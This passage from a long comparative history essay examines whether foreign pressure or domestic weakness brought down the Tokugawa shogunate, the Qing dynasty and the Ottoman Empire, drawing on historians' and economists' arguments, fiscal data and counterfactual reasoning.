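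Bytheway and Chaiklin (2016), in *Reconsidering the Yokohama "Gold Rush" of 1859*, link the currency trouble, through hyperinflation, to the change of regime. Foreigners may not have been wholly to blame for the currency trouble, however. Shikano argues that the shogunate's deficit was so large that it would soon have debased its gold coins anyway. This is plausible, since it had debased them repeatedly before 1853, but some of the deficit came from spending on defence against foreigners.

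### The shogunate lets go of its hostages

In 1854 a leading lord, Matsudaira Shungaku, proposed that lords come to Edo only once every three or four years, so that they could spend the money on coastal defence. The shogunate refused to change what it called ancestral law. In 1862 the emperor's court had Matsudaira appointed to lead the government, and he cut the required stay to 100 days every three years and let the lords' families, who were held in Edo as hostages, go home. According to Honjo, officials hoped to save part of the system before the lords openly defied it. The change instead hastened the system's collapse, and when the shogunate ordered the families back in 1864, very few came.

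The old rule was expensive and did nothing for national defence, but it had kept the lords from rebelling. Any reform that helped the domains fight foreigners would also make it easier for them to overthrow the shogun.

Meanwhile, samurai who wanted the foreigners out were dragging the shogunate into conflicts it could not control. In September 1862 men from Satsuma killed Charles Richardson, a British merchant. The shogunate paid Britain £100,000, and in August 1863 British ships bombarded Satsuma's capital, Kagoshima. Earlier in 1863 the young shogun, Iemochi, had gone to Kyoto, the first shogun to do so in more than two centuries, and the court had pressed him into setting a date for expelling the foreigners. On that date Choshu, another strong south-western domain, began firing on foreign ships in the Shimonoseki strait. In September 1864 British, French, Dutch and American warships destroyed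 Choshu's guns, and the shogunate paid $1.5 million in compensation for the domain's attacks.

The defeats convinced leaders in Satsuma and Choshu that Japan could not drive the foreigners out with the weapons it had. The two domains bought Western ships and rifles and remained hostile to the shogunate.

### Defeat at home

Choshu's troops attacked Kyoto in the summer of 1864, and the shogunate sent an army that made Choshu submit almost without fighting. Early the next year, radicals took back control of the domain in a short civil war. Satsuma then helped Choshu buy about 7,300 rifles from Thomas Glover, a Scottish merchant in Nagasaki, and the two domains made a secret alliance in early 1866.

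The shogunate attacked Choshu again that summer. Satsuma refused to join in, and several other lords made little effort. Choshu's soldiers, some of them commoners with Western drill and rifles, held or beat back a much larger force. Meanwhile, riots over the price of rice broke out in Osaka and Edo. In August Iemochi died at 20, and the shogunate used the mourning as an excuse for a truce. The failed campaign made it plain that the shogunate could no longer punish a disobedient domain.

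The shogunate's response showed that it could still change. The new shogun, Yoshinobu, set up separate departments for the army, navy, finance, home affairs and foreign affairs, with advice from the French minister, Léon Roches. He opened high offices to talented men of lower rank and looked into new taxes on trade, houses and consumer goods. French officers arrived to train his troops. The shogunate had already begun a modern shipyard at Yokosuka and bought about $3.3 million worth of foreign warships and steamers, though it failed to get a French loan of 6 million ryo for the Choshu campaign.

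Honjo reports that these reforms worried the men planning to overthrow the shogunate, including Kido Koin of Choshu and the court noble Iwakura Tomomi, because the Tokugawa might recover their strength. As in Poland-Lithuania in 1792, late reform gave the regime's enemies a reason to act quickly. They were also lucky that Emperor Komei died in January 1867. He had disliked the treaties but had no wish to destroy the shogunate, and his successor was only 14.

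In November 1867 Yoshinobu formally returned his authority to the emperor, probably hoping to lead a new council of lords and keep his lands. On 3 January 1868 troops from Satsuma and its allies seized the palace gates in Kyoto, and the court declared the shogunate abolished. This takeover in the emperor's name is known as the Meiji Restoration. The court soon demanded that Yoshinobu give up land as well as office. At the end of the month, about 5,000 men, mainly from Satsuma and Choshu, defeated roughly 15,000 of his troops at Toba and Fushimi, just south of Kyoto. Yoshinobu fled to Edo and surrendered the castle that spring, but his last supporters held out in the north until June 1869. Western governments declared themselves neutral, although Western merchants had armed both sides.

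### What historians blame

The first explanations focused mostly on domestic causes. In the 1870s the writer Fukuzawa Yukichi blamed a despotism in which ancestry decided who held power and everything stagnated. According to *Katsu Kaishu and the Historiography of the Meiji Restoration*, however, he also had to admit some progress.

E. H. Norman, a Canadian diplomat and historian, gave the best-known economic account in 1940. He argued that lower-ranking samurai led the overthrow with money from the great merchants, while peasant revolts weakened the old order from below. Willamette University's *Interpretations of the Meiji Restoration* quotes him calling the Restoration "the harvest of peasant revolt". But he also thought that the revolts were fiercest in the rich domains that opposed the shogunate. If so, unrest hurt the winners at least as much as the shogunate, and it can't explain which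 side won. The merchants' money doesn't explain the outcome either, because the shogunate drew on it too. In 1867 it made reluctant Osaka merchants set up a trading company to help pay for opening the ports.

Norman took the foreigners into account, but Bix says in *Rereading E.H. Norman* that he exaggerated the threat to Japan's independence and that later research has overtaken much of his analysis. The charge of exaggeration matters less here than it might seem to, because a threat that frightened Japanese leaders could bring down the shogunate even if Western governments had no plans to conquer Japan.

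The British historian W. G. Beasley takes a similar view in *The Meiji Restoration* (1972). He traces the overthrow to a growing sense of national danger and pride after contact with the West, rather than to poverty or class struggle. He also recognizes domestic causes, noting that most of the men who took charge after 1864 were samurai of low or middle rank whose influence no longer matched their official place in society. Social change therefore helps explain who led the movement, and the foreign threat explains when it began.

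The winners kept the treaties, which is a difficulty for Beasley. Honjo concludes that the shogunate's enemies had used hostility to foreigners against it and dropped that hostility once they had won. Beasley replies, on the related question of loyalty to the emperor, that the men involved took that loyalty seriously, at least as a political tool. Either appeal could have worked politically only if many people believed in it.

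Totman's *The Collapse of the Tokugawa Bakufu (1862–1868)* (1980) focuses on the shogunate itself ("bakufu" in Japanese) and dates its loss of primacy to the reforms of 1862–63. Those reforms came before the Western attack on Shimonoseki and three years before the failed war against Choshu, so the defeat of 1866 confirmed a loss of control that had already happened. More recently, Ravina's *To Stand with the Nations of the World* places the Restoration in world history, moving from Japan's long peace to "the crisis of imperialism" before turning to reform and revolution.

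### Would it have survived without the West?

Japanese observers at the time described their situation with a phrase from Chinese historians, "troubles within, disaster from without". *The Meiji Restoration* (2008), a chapter in the Cambridge History of Japan, notes that much of the research since then has focused on how serious the domestic troubles would have been without the disaster from abroad.

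If the Western powers had stayed away from 1853 to 1868, the shogunate would have had no treaties to sign against the emperor's wishes, no compensation to pay and far less reason to release its hostages. Choshu would have had no modern rifles. Samurai poverty and debt would have continued, but the regime had come through famine, revolt and failed reform in the 1830s and 1840s with its authority over the lords intact. It would very probably have survived 1868, though we can't know whether it would have lasted until 1950.

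A more flexible shogunate might have survived the arrival of the West. The government that replaced it faced the same foreign powers under the same treaties, and survived. In 1871 it replaced the domains with prefectures under central control, and the reform worked, at least for a new government. Oguri Kozuke-no-suke, one of the shogun's own officials, had suggested the same thing in the 1860s but found little support. Koyama, Moriguchi and Sng (2018), in *Geopolitics and Asia's little divergence*, argue that a country of Japan's size had good reason to pool its resources in this way once the West threatened it.

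Abolishing the domains might not have worked for the shogunate. A shogun with 15% of the land would have had to persuade or defeat lords who held most of the rest, and Satsuma and Choshu would surely have fought him. Sharing power with the strongest lords would have been easier, and in the 1850s it might have kept the Tokugawa at the head of the government. But it would also have ended their exclusive right to rule, which was central to the regime, so flexibility might have saved the family without saving the shogunate.

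Western pressure and the shogunate's own rules probably brought it down together. The West created a crisis that the shogunate would not otherwise have faced, and the rules that had kept the lords weak and divided left it unable to organise a national response. The evidence for the foreign cause is stronger, because the shogunate's record before 1853 shows the problems it could survive without a foreign rival, while no shogun tried to govern without the old rules until it was too late.

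## What brought down the Qing dynasty?

The Manchus, a people from the far north-east, took Beijing in 1644 and ruled China as the Qing dynasty until February 1912. Like the Tokugawa shogunate, the Qing fell to their own subjects after decades of foreign pressure, but they had nearly fallen once before, which the shogunate had not. In the 1850s and 1860s they survived a civil war that killed at least 20 million people. Half a century later, a mutiny in one garrison city set off a revolt that ended their rule in four months.

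### More people, the same land tax

In *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, Orlandi, Hoyer and colleagues (2023) estimate that the population grew from 125 million in 1700 to over 400 million in 1850. By their figures, farmland hardly expanded, so the amount per person fell from about 0.3 hectares in 1766 to less than 0.2 in 1812.

The land tax supplied more than 80% of state revenue. It was a fixed sum of silver per plot that hardly changed from one generation to the next. In *Size and Dynastic Decline* (2011), the economist Tuan-Hwee Sng calculated that the state's whole revenue could have fed and clothed 9.6% of the population in 1685, 4.1% in 1791 and 2.3% in 1848. Three-quarters of that fall came before 1791, about fifty years before China's first war with Britain. *Fiscal Policy and Institutions in Imperial China*, an encyclopedia article,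 describes the Qing state as probably the smallest, relative to its economy, of any dynasty since the first Chinese empire in the third century BC.

A small state could still pay for small wars out of savings. The central treasury held an average of nearly 50 million taels of silver between 1723 and 1795, according to Rawski and Rawski's *Taiping-era War Finance in Qing China* (2023). (A tael was about 37 grams, and around seven taels supported one person for a year in 1800.) In 1796 the White Lotus rebellion, a religious uprising, broke out in central China. Orlandi and colleagues estimate that suppressing it cost 53 million taels, and other estimates are about twice as high. The treasury never recovered, and in October 1850 it held 1.87 million taels.

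Government posts did not keep up with the population either. Men qualified for office mainly by passing examinations in the Confucian classics. The pass rate in the national round in Beijing fell from 6.2% in 1691 to 3.5% in 1850. The government also sold more than 315,000 degrees between 1820 and 1850 to raise money, which added to the number of qualified men without a post. By 1871, just over half of all officials had bought their way into office, compared with 22% in 1764.

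### Why the emperor could not simply raise taxes

Sng attributes the low taxes to the size of the empire. The emperor relied on 1,500 county magistrates to collect his taxes, but he could not watch them, and some were weeks away. Sng's model has four parties: a ruler, tax officials, a local elite with connections at court, and peasants with none. Officials add an illegal surcharge to the peasants' bills but not to the elite's, because the elite can complain to the ruler.

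Call the official tax rate t and the surcharge rate s. An official chooses s to make this as large as possible:

s·Y − q(s)·U

Y is the peasants' total income, s is the share the official takes, q(s) is the chance that the ruler catches him, and U is the punishment. The chance of being caught rises faster and faster as s increases, so the official raises s until the gain from taking a slightly larger share, Y, equals the extra punishment he can expect, q′(s)·U. If the ruler lives far away and has poor information, the chance of being caught rises more slowly with s, and the official takes a larger share. He also takes a larger share when the peasants' total income grows, because each percentage point is then worth more to him.

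Peasants revolt if the ruler and his officials together take more than a certain share of their income, so the ruler can tax only what is left of that share after the officials take theirs. Economic growth gives him more income to tax, but it also raises the officials' share, which lowers the tax rate he can set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that peasants will tolerate losing 20% of their income in total. If they earn 100 and officials take 5%, the ruler can collect 15. If they earn 200 and officials take 13%, he can collect only 14. Past some level of population, further growth reduces the state's revenue.

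Sng tested this on data from about 1820. Prefectures farther from Beijing paid less land tax per person, and their counties were more thinly spread. Distance from Kaifeng or Nanjing, capitals under earlier dynasties, did not predict how thinly counties were spread, so the pattern was probably not just inherited from those dynasties. He also cites an estimate that the average magistrate took 30,000 taels a year on top of his lawful pay. Together, magistrates would have taken 45 million taels, more than the roughly 40 million that reached the state, although Sng accepts that such estimates are open to question. Sng and Moriguchi later extended the argument to a comparison with Japan.

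Ma and Rubin, in *Paradox of Power*, give a different reason for the same low taxes. No law stopped an emperor from seizing his officials' wealth, so he couldn't convincingly promise not to. In place of that promise, emperors kept the tax administration weak, paid officials badly and let them keep what they squeezed out of taxpayers. In both theories, the weakness came from inside the regime. But the limits on taxation they describe weren't absolute, because state revenue roughly doubled between the 1840s and the early 1890s, mostly from taxes on trade. Sng's model can partly explain this increase, because a new customs service collected a good share of the new money, and its foreign managers were much easier to supervise than 1,500 magistrates.

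### The Taiping war

In 1850 a rebellion began in the south under Hong Xiuquan, who had failed the examinations four times and believed he was the younger brother of Jesus. Almost all his senior commanders had also failed the examinations. His Taiping armies took Nanjing in 1853 and held it for 11 years.

Nobody counted the dead, and estimates vary widely. Orlandi and colleagues say over 20 million, Surf Wiki gives a range of 20 to 30 million, and the Naked Capitalism research column *Stationary Bandits, State Capacity, and the Malthusian Transition* (2018) cites an estimate of 70 million. Other rebellions overlapped with this one, and *Public Finance* (2022), a chapter in the Cambridge Economic History of China, says that up to a quarter of the population had died by 1880, though it notes that the numbers are debated. Even the lowest of these figures makes the rebellion the worst domestic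 crisis of any regime discussed so far.

The dynasty was also close to fiscal collapse. The land tax, which had brought in over 20 million taels a year, yielded less than 6 million in 1861, and provincial officials seized silver on its way to the capital. The court issued debased coins and unbacked paper money. Most historians have called this a fiasco, but Rawski and Rawski disagree. The new money had a face value of about 61 million taels, only some 3% of all the money in the country, so they think disrupted farming and trade did more than the new money to raise prices. They also think the new money kept the government going while provincial officials built new armies.

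The court defeated the Taiping rebels by letting trusted officials such as Zeng Guofan recruit their own soldiers and pay for them with a new tax on goods in transit. Zeng's Hunan Army took Nanjing in 1864. Earlier emperors had closely guarded their control of troops and money, so giving it up suggests that the Qing were not rigid in every respect. The central government never fully regained that control.

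Britain and France both fought the Qing and helped them during this crisis. In 1860 their armies marched on Beijing and burned the emperor's summer palace, and that same summer their soldiers defended Shanghai against the Taiping. Once the dynasty had signed the treaties they wanted, the two governments preferred it to the rebels. They let their officers command a Chinese force, the Ever Victorious Army, and the Qing government also received Western steamships and rifles. Surf Wiki puts the Ever Victorious Army at 3,500 to 5,000 men and the Hunan Army at 130,000, so foreigners were never the main fighting force. They probably shortened the war around Shanghai, but it was just as important that they stopped attacking the Qing while the rebellion continued.

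Foreign influence began even earlier. Hong took much of his religion from a missionary pamphlet, and the opening of Shanghai to trade after 1842 had put porters and boatmen in the south out of work. But the fiscal weakness and the large number of failed examination candidates long predated the first defeat by a foreign power. The dynasty survived the 1850s, which suggests that domestic strain alone was not enough to end it.

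### Can population pressure predict the fall?

Orlandi and colleagues make the most systematic case for domestic causes. They use structural-demographic theory, which holds that states become unstable when ordinary people grow poorer, too many would-be elites compete for too few positions, and the government runs short of money. For each decade from 1640 to 1910 they calculated a stress index:

stress = (people per unit of farmland) × (people per top examination degree) × (deficit ÷ revenue)

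The researchers then compared this stress index with the amount of internal war in each decade, using a list of 57 conflicts. The index accounted for about half of the variation. High stress in one decade also predicted more internal war in the next, even after allowing for wars that were still going on. Foreign wars, droughts and famines had no significant link to internal war. The researchers conclude that domestic strain largely drove the end of imperial rule, although foreign attacks helped set off the final crises.

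This result is less reliable than the statistics make it appear. The study has only 28 data points, some of them interpolated, and both stress and internal war were low in the first half of the dynasty and high in the second. Two series that each rise once over 270 years will often correlate whether or not one causes the other. Two of the index's three parts also mostly track population, because farmland and the number of degrees changed much less than the number of people.

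Foreign causes also affect the index through the deficit. Orlandi and colleagues acknowledge that unsuccessful foreign wars after 1830 did much to increase the deficit. Their separate measure of foreign war is based on years of fighting rather than results, so a long victorious campaign on the frontier counts for more than the eight-month war with Japan in which China lost its navy.

More seriously, the index predicts rebellions, and the dynasty survived the rebellions. Stress peaked in the 1840s and had eased by the end of the century, when there were fewer people to feed and the examination pass rate had recovered to 5.5%. The theory explains well why rebellion broke out in 1850, but it doesn't by itself explain why the dynasty fell in 1911.

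### What defeat cost

Before 1895, foreign wars drained the treasury less than rebellions did. Suppressing the Taiping Rebellion cost over 290 million taels, while the indemnities from the two Opium Wars, fought against Britain and, in the second, France as well, came to about 31 million. Rawski and Rawski blame the 1842 indemnity for the empty treasury of 1850, but in 1843 inspectors also discovered that more than 9 million taels, most of the recorded balance, were missing from the vault.

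Japan's victory in 1895 left the Qing with a much larger indemnity than earlier defeats had. The table compares the indemnities with state revenue at the time, assuming about 40 million taels a year in the 1840s and about 90 million in the 1890s.

| War | Indemnity in taels | Compared with state income |
|---|---|---|
| First Opium War, 1839–42 | 14.7 million | Over four months of revenue |
| Second Opium War, 1856–60 | 16 million | More than a year and a half of wartime land tax |
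| War with Japan, 1894–95 | 230 million | About two and a half years of revenue |
| Boxer war, 1900–01 | 450 million | About five years of revenue |

The government paid Japan by borrowing from European banks. Soon afterward, the court backed the Boxers, an anti-foreign movement in north China, and declared war on the foreign powers. Eight countries sent troops, which took Beijing in August 1900. According to Chiculture, a Hong Kong educational site, the settlement required China to pay about 980 million taels over 39 years, including 4% interest, with customs and salt revenue as security. The payments averaged 25 million taels a year, over a quarter of the government's annual revenue in the 1890s.

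The Qing managed to pay. The 1911 budget showed revenue of about 300 million taels, though some of the increase was provincial money that Beijing had not known about. The rest of the increase came largely from new taxes and surcharges, which set off riots in many counties. Taxpayers could see that much of the money was going abroad.

Defeat by Japan also did political damage. Chinese officials had for centuries regarded Japan as a pupil, and it had now beaten China with methods that both countries had started to adopt in the 1860s. The emperor attempted rapid reform in 1898, but a palace coup ended it after about a hundred days. After the Boxer disaster, the conservatives who had stopped him, led by the Empress Dowager Cixi, began a more ambitious reform programme of their own.

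### The New Policies

From 1901 the court set up modern schools, sent students to Japan, reorganised the ministries and trained a Western-style force, the New Army. In 1908 it published a nine-year timetable for a constitution. Few governments of the time attempted so much in a decade, so it's hard to call the Qing of these years unable to change.

The most drastic step was to end the civil service examinations, which had existed for 1,300 years. In January 1904 the court planned to phase them out over about a decade. Then Japan defeated Russia, reformers credited the victory to Japan's schools, and on 2 September 1905 Cixi abolished the examinations at every level. At least two million men had been competing for about 30,000 places in each round of the entry-level test. Those who passed gained tax exemption and local standing, even if they never held office. Studying abroad, one of the main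 new routes to elite status, cost far more than most of these men's families could afford.

Bai and Jia (2015), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, estimated how the loss of the examinations in 1905 affected support for revolution. China's provinces were divided into prefectures, 262 in all, and each had a fixed quota of entry-level passes. The quotas did not follow population, so a man's chances depended heavily on where he lived. If losing the examinations turned men against the dynasty, prefectures with more passes per person should have produced more revolutionaries after 1905 but not before.

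Bai and Jia traced the home prefectures of 1,277 people who joined revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906. In an average year, a prefecture had a 16% chance of producing at least one new member. After the Qing abolished the civil service exams, that chance was 7.7 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been in prefectures with exam quotas one standard deviation above the average (on a logarithmic scale). Before abolition, the quotas made no difference. High-quota prefectures were also about 5 percentage points more likely to have an early uprising in 1911, against an average of 15%. The quotas had no connection with Boxer violence in 1899–1901, so these places were not simply more rebellious.

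This is good evidence that abolition pushed some men towards revolution, but it does not show that abolition brought down the dynasty. We can't tell from a comparison between places how many revolutionaries there would have been in total if the examinations had continued. The timing also complicates the link, because a quarter of the 1905 recruits to the largest group, Sun Yat-sen's Revolutionary Alliance, founded that August, joined before the examinations ended. But Hu Hanmin, one of its leaders, thought abolition was essential. Bai and Jia quote him asking "who would have followed the revolution if the exam were not abolished?"

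### From a railway to an abdication

In 1909 a small electorate of educated and propertied men elected provincial assemblies, which the court intended to be advisory. The assemblies soon organised national petitions for a parliament. In 1910 the court promised one for 1913 and told the petitioners to go home. Cixi had died in 1908, leaving a child on the throne and his father, Prince Chun, as regent. When the regent appointed China's first cabinet in May 1911, only four of its 13 members were Han Chinese, who made up the great majority of the population.

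In the same month the government nationalised the main railway projects and borrowed £6 million from British, French, German and American banks to build them. It had a sound case for nationalising, because the provincial companies had raised a lot of money and laid very little track. But the company in Sichuan, in the west, had raised its capital through a levy on landholders, so thousands of families owned shares. The government refused to cover the money that the company's managers had lost by speculating in Shanghai. Assembly leaders organised strikes and a tax boycott. In September the governor-general arrested them, and his guards shot dozens of protesters.

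Beijing sent troops to Sichuan from neighbouring Hubei, which reduced the garrison at Wuchang, on the Yangzi. Revolutionaries had been recruiting inside the New Army there. On 9 October one of their bombs went off by accident, and the police found membership lists. The next evening, soldiers who expected to be arrested mutinied, and the governor-general fled. By the end of November most provinces had declared independence, many with the support of their assemblies.

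The dynasty still had the best army in the country, but its soldiers were loyal to Yuan Shikai, the general who had built it. The regent had dismissed Yuan in 1909, and the court now called him back. His troops recaptured two of the three cities around Wuchang, and then he stopped and negotiated with the rebels. Foreign governments stayed neutral this time. Their banks refused to lend to either side, and foreign customs officials kept the customs revenue to secure China's debts. On 12 February 1912 the court announced the emperor's abdication, and Yuan became president of the new republic.

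### Did reform kill the dynasty?

Nearly everyone important to the 1911 revolution owed their position to the New Policies. The mutineers belonged to the New Army, the assemblies gave provincial leaders a way to act together, and many revolutionaries had studied in Japan. The railway loan was part of the same drive to modernise. The court adopted this programme because it had been defeated; in 1898 it had rejected much milder reforms.

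Reform was dangerous, but it was not necessarily the fatal mistake, since the alternative was to go on losing wars. The assemblies spent their first year asking for a constitution sooner, and many of their members would probably have settled for a monarchy that shared power with them. Instead, the court gave provincial leaders a platform, then took away their railways and filled the cabinet with Manchus. A regent who conceded more, or who had not dismissed Yuan, might have kept the dynasty on the throne for some time.

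Without foreign rivals after 1894, the Qing would have had no huge indemnities to pay and little reason to abolish the examinations or train a new army so quickly. Domestic strain was also lower than in the 1850s, which the dynasty had survived, so it would probably have lasted beyond 1912. However, the provinces would have kept the power they had gained from the Taiping war, and a child emperor would still have been a risk.

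It is harder to judge for China than for Japan whether a more flexible regime could have coped with the same rivals. Japan's new government quickly became stronger than the old one, but China's did not. In *The Century of State Failure*, Guan, Karaman and colleagues (2025) compiled tax and debt figures from 1850 to 1949 and found that the state stayed weak throughout, under both the emperors and the republic, because the central government never gained sole control of armed force. Reform would have had a better chance in the 1870s, when the rebellions were over and revenue was recovering, but the court would have had to take control of armies and taxes back from the officials who had just saved the dynasty.

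### Fairbank and Cohen

For a generation after the Second World War, most American historians explained all this as a response to the West. The approach is associated with John King Fairbank of Harvard, who edited *China's Response to the West* (1954) with Ssu-yü Teng. In this account, China had a stable Confucian order that changed only within its own traditions. Western trade and gunboats then posed a challenge that China had no means of understanding, and the nineteenth century was mainly a series of reactions that came too late or did too little.

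Paul Cohen, a former student of Fairbank's, attacked this view in *Discovering History in China* (1984). He objected that it treated the Chinese as merely reacting to Westerners and encouraged historians to ignore whatever had little to do with foreigners. He divided the late Qing into zones by how much the West had shaped them. Treaty ports and modern arsenals were responses to the West. The Taiping rebellion was partly one, but grew mainly out of Chinese conditions. Much else, including population growth and the struggles over land and office, would have happened without the West. Cohen wanted historians to begin with Chinese problems as Chinese people saw them.

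The fiscal evidence supports Cohen's account of the long decline. Fairbank's approach does little to explain the White Lotus rebellion or the fall in real tax revenue over about a century before the Opium War. It also does not easily explain the dynasty's survival. The Qing lost to Britain in 1842 and to Britain and France in 1860, but recovered well enough to reconquer Xinjiang, in the far west, in the 1870s.

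Cohen criticised how historians chose their questions, and he never denied that foreigners mattered. But a history that starts from domestic problems does not explain the dynasty's last 17 years well, because the largest debts, the model for the new schools and the army, and the railway loan all came from abroad. It is weakest at explaining why no new dynasty took hold afterwards. Rebels had brought down Chinese dynasties many times before, and a new emperor had always taken over sooner or later. When Yuan Shikai tried to become emperor in 1915, his own generals turned against him and he gave up within three months.

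## What brought down the Ottoman Empire?

The Ottoman dynasty ruled from Istanbul for more than four and a half centuries. At its height, its empire included the Balkans, Anatolia and most of the Arab Middle East and North Africa. It ended in November 1922, when a Turkish nationalist assembly in Ankara abolished the sultanate. The assembly's army had spent more than two years fighting foreign occupation, and foreign troops still occupied Istanbul. As in Japan and China, the dynasty's own subjects removed it after heavy foreign pressure. Unlike those two regimes, the Ottomans had spent most of the previous century reforming.

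### Was the late empire rigid?

For much of the twentieth century, historians described a long decline that began after the death of Suleiman the Magnificent in 1566. The best-known version in English is Bernard Lewis's *The Emergence of Modern Turkey* (1961). *Three Waves of Late Ottoman Historiography, 1950-2007* (Emrence 2007) explains that Lewis presented the nineteenth century as Western impact and domestic response, much as Fairbank did for China. The textbook *Foundations of the Modern Middle East* still gives printing as an example of conservative resistance. The government allowed no press for Turkish books until 1727, almost three centuries after Europeans began using one, but the textbook wrongly applies that date to all presses. Jewish printers had worked in Istanbul from the 1490s.

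Few specialists now accept this account. A decline from 1566 to 1922 would have lasted longer than Qing rule, and a government that was failing for that long must also have been doing something right. Another textbook, *Ottoman Crisis and Adaptation, 1566-1768*, describes a flexible government that dealt successfully with a series of crises. *From Decline to Transformation* (2022), however, argues that this newer view repeats the old history under a more attractive name, because it still concentrates on state institutions and depends on an unstated theory of modernisation.

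### Where the taxes went

Tax records show that the empire was flexible, but only within limits. In *Ottoman State Finances in European Perspective, 1500–1914*, Karaman and Pamuk (2010) calculated the central treasury's income in tons of silver from more than 40 budgets dating from 1523 to 1788, and compared it with that of nine European states. In the sixteenth century, only France and Spain collected more than the sultan. By the 1780s, Ottoman income was barely higher than in the 1560s, while that of most rivals had risen sharply.

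Karaman and Pamuk break revenue into four parts:

revenue = population × real income per person × price level × share of income taxed

The provinces that paid taxes to Istanbul had about 20 million people throughout this period, while the populations of many European countries doubled. Prices in silver also rose faster in western Europe, but this mattered less for war, because soldiers and guns cost more there too. Real income per person was much higher only in Britain and the Dutch Republic. The share of income that reached the treasury depended most on how a country was governed. It probably stayed below 4% in the Ottoman Empire, while in most of Europe it rose from under 5% to between 5% and 10%.

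The Ottoman share was so low because middlemen kept most of the money. Under a system called tax farming, the treasury sold contracts to collect a district's taxes. The contracts first lasted a year, then three years or more, and from the end of the seventeenth century, life. After losing a war to Russia in 1774, the government also began selling the public shares in future tax income. Each change raised cash quickly but gave away later revenue, and none stopped middlemen from keeping most of the taxes. By the eighteenth century, only about a third of taxes, after collection costs, reached the treasury. In England, about 90% of all taxes did, even before subtracting those costs.

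In 1700 the Ottoman army had about 130,000 men, more than the Austrian and Russian armies combined. By 1780 it had 120,000, while Austria had 253,000 and Russia 408,000. Military historians tend to blame Ottoman defeats on poor organisation, technology and discipline. Karaman and Pamuk argue that a lack of money caused much of this, since the janissaries, the old standing infantry, were short of equipment and rarely received their full pay on time.

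### Reform from Selim III to the Young Turks

Selim III, who became sultan in 1789, created a new infantry force with European training. The janissaries saw it as a threat to their privileges, and in 1807 they and their allies overthrew him. This fits the definition of rigidity well, because Austria and Russia had already beaten the old Ottoman army with such troops.

The following century fits much less well. Mahmud II destroyed the janissaries in 1826, and by the late 1830s his new army had 120,000 men. He also broke the power of many provincial notables, who had collected taxes and kept private troops. He paid for part of this by debasing the currency. Between 1808 and 1839, it lost more than 80% of its silver, and consumer prices rose more than fivefold.

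In 1839 his successor launched the Tanzimat, or "reordering", a programme of legal and administrative reform that lasted until the 1870s. Its founding decree promised subjects of every religion security of life and property, along with regular taxation and conscription. Officials tried to abolish tax farming immediately, but they had too few collectors in the provinces. Revenue collapsed, and the government had to bring back the tax farmers. It was now willing to change but not yet able to carry out its reforms, which is a different weakness from rigidity.

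Political reform was less steady. A constitution of 1876 created a parliament, but Sultan Abdulhamid II closed it after little more than a year. He ruled as an autocrat for three decades, though he kept building schools, railways and telegraph lines. In 1908 the Committee of Union and Progress (CUP), the main organisation of the Young Turk reformers, forced him to restore the constitution.

The reforms brought in money. Central revenue rose more than fifteenfold between the 1780s and the First World War, or by just over 2% a year. Karaman and Pamuk think this helped the empire survive until the war. But other European governments' revenues also grew, as rapid economic growth now added to the gains from better tax collection. The Ottomans were still behind most of them in 1914.

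### Revolts with foreign help

The empire lost much of its territory through a mixture of revolt and foreign intervention. The table below, based on standard histories, separates the two as far as possible.

| Territory | Domestic part | Foreign part |
|---|---|---|
| Serbia | Revolts from 1804 | Russian victories led to autonomy in 1830 and independence in 1878 |
| Greece | Revolt from 1821 | Britain, France and Russia destroyed the sultan's fleet in 1827 and recognised Greek independence in 1830 |
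| Egypt | Its governor rebelled in 1831 | European powers limited his gains in 1840, and Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 |
| Bosnia-Herzegovina | Revolt from 1875 | Austria-Hungary occupied it in 1878 and annexed it in 1908 |
| Bulgaria | Revolt in 1876 | Russia invaded in 1877, which led to autonomy and, in 1908, independence |
| Libya | No major revolt | Italy invaded in 1911 |
| Macedonia | Revolt in 1903 and years of guerrilla fighting | Bulgaria, Greece and Serbia conquered it in 1912 |
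| Arab provinces in Asia | Revolt in western Arabia from 1916 | Britain armed the rebels and conquered most of the region by late 1918 |

Revolts without foreign help tended to fail. Ottoman and Egyptian troops had recovered most of southern Greece before European fleets intervened, and Ottoman forces crushed the Bulgarian revolt of 1876 within weeks. But a failed revolt could still bring in a foreign army. Reports of massacres in Bulgaria turned British opinion against the Ottomans, which made it easier for Russia to invade the next year without Britain joining the war.

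Aksakal's *The Ottoman Road to War in 1914* argues that the question of the empire's nationalities was neither purely domestic nor purely foreign. Michael Reynolds's *Shattering Empires* (2011), a history of the Ottoman and Russian collapses, puts more weight on the foreign part. It explains the clash between the two empires by competition among states rather than by conflicting nationalisms. The failed revolts support Reynolds, at least for the Balkans. Yet a foreign government could make little use of a nationalist movement until local people were willing to fight for it.

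Each loss of territory also made further losses more likely. The empire lost the province's taxpayers and recruits, and Muslim refugees fled into the remaining territory. The share of the sultan's subjects living in his European provinces fell from perhaps half before 1878 to a fifth by the early twentieth century.

### Rivals that kept the empire alive

Foreign powers also rescued the dynasty, most clearly from one of its own governors. Muhammad Ali, an Ottoman officer who had governed Egypt since 1805, built a European-style conscript army before the sultan did. He invaded Syria in 1831, and in December 1832 his son Ibrahim defeated the main Ottoman army at Konya, which left the road to Istanbul open. Mahmud II asked Russia, the empire's most dangerous enemy, for help. Russian troops camped beside the Bosporus in 1833, and the Egyptians withdrew from Anatolia.

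In 1839 the Egyptians won another battle, Mahmud died within days, and the Ottoman admiral took the fleet to Alexandria and surrendered it to Muhammad Ali. This time Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia intervened together and made him give up Syria, though his family kept Egypt.

The European powers acted in their own interests. *The Ottoman Empire, 1700–1922* (Quataert, 2000) explains that the empire's neighbours wanted Ottoman land for themselves or, failing that, to keep it from their rivals. Britain worried about its route to India, and Russia preferred a weak sultan to a vigorous new ruler in Istanbul. In the Crimean War of 1853–56, Britain and France fought alongside the Ottomans against Russia. In 1878, after Russian troops came within a few miles of Istanbul, the other powers made Russia give up part of its gains. Britain took over Cyprus in the same settlement.

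This protection makes it hard to judge how the empire would have fared without its rivals. If every foreign power had disappeared in 1832, Muhammad Ali might well have replaced the Ottoman dynasty, and historians would now describe its fall as internal. If only Russia had disappeared, the dynasty would have been safer in most decades. The sultan was weak in 1832 partly because he had lost a war to Russia three years earlier. If Britain and France had disappeared but Russia had remained, the empire might have ended by 1878.

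The rivalry that had protected the empire then faded. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882, which gave it a firmer hold on the route to India, and settled its main disputes with Russia in Asia in 1907. In the spring of 1915, Britain and France, now at war with the Ottomans, promised Istanbul to Russia.

### Foreign creditors collect the taxes

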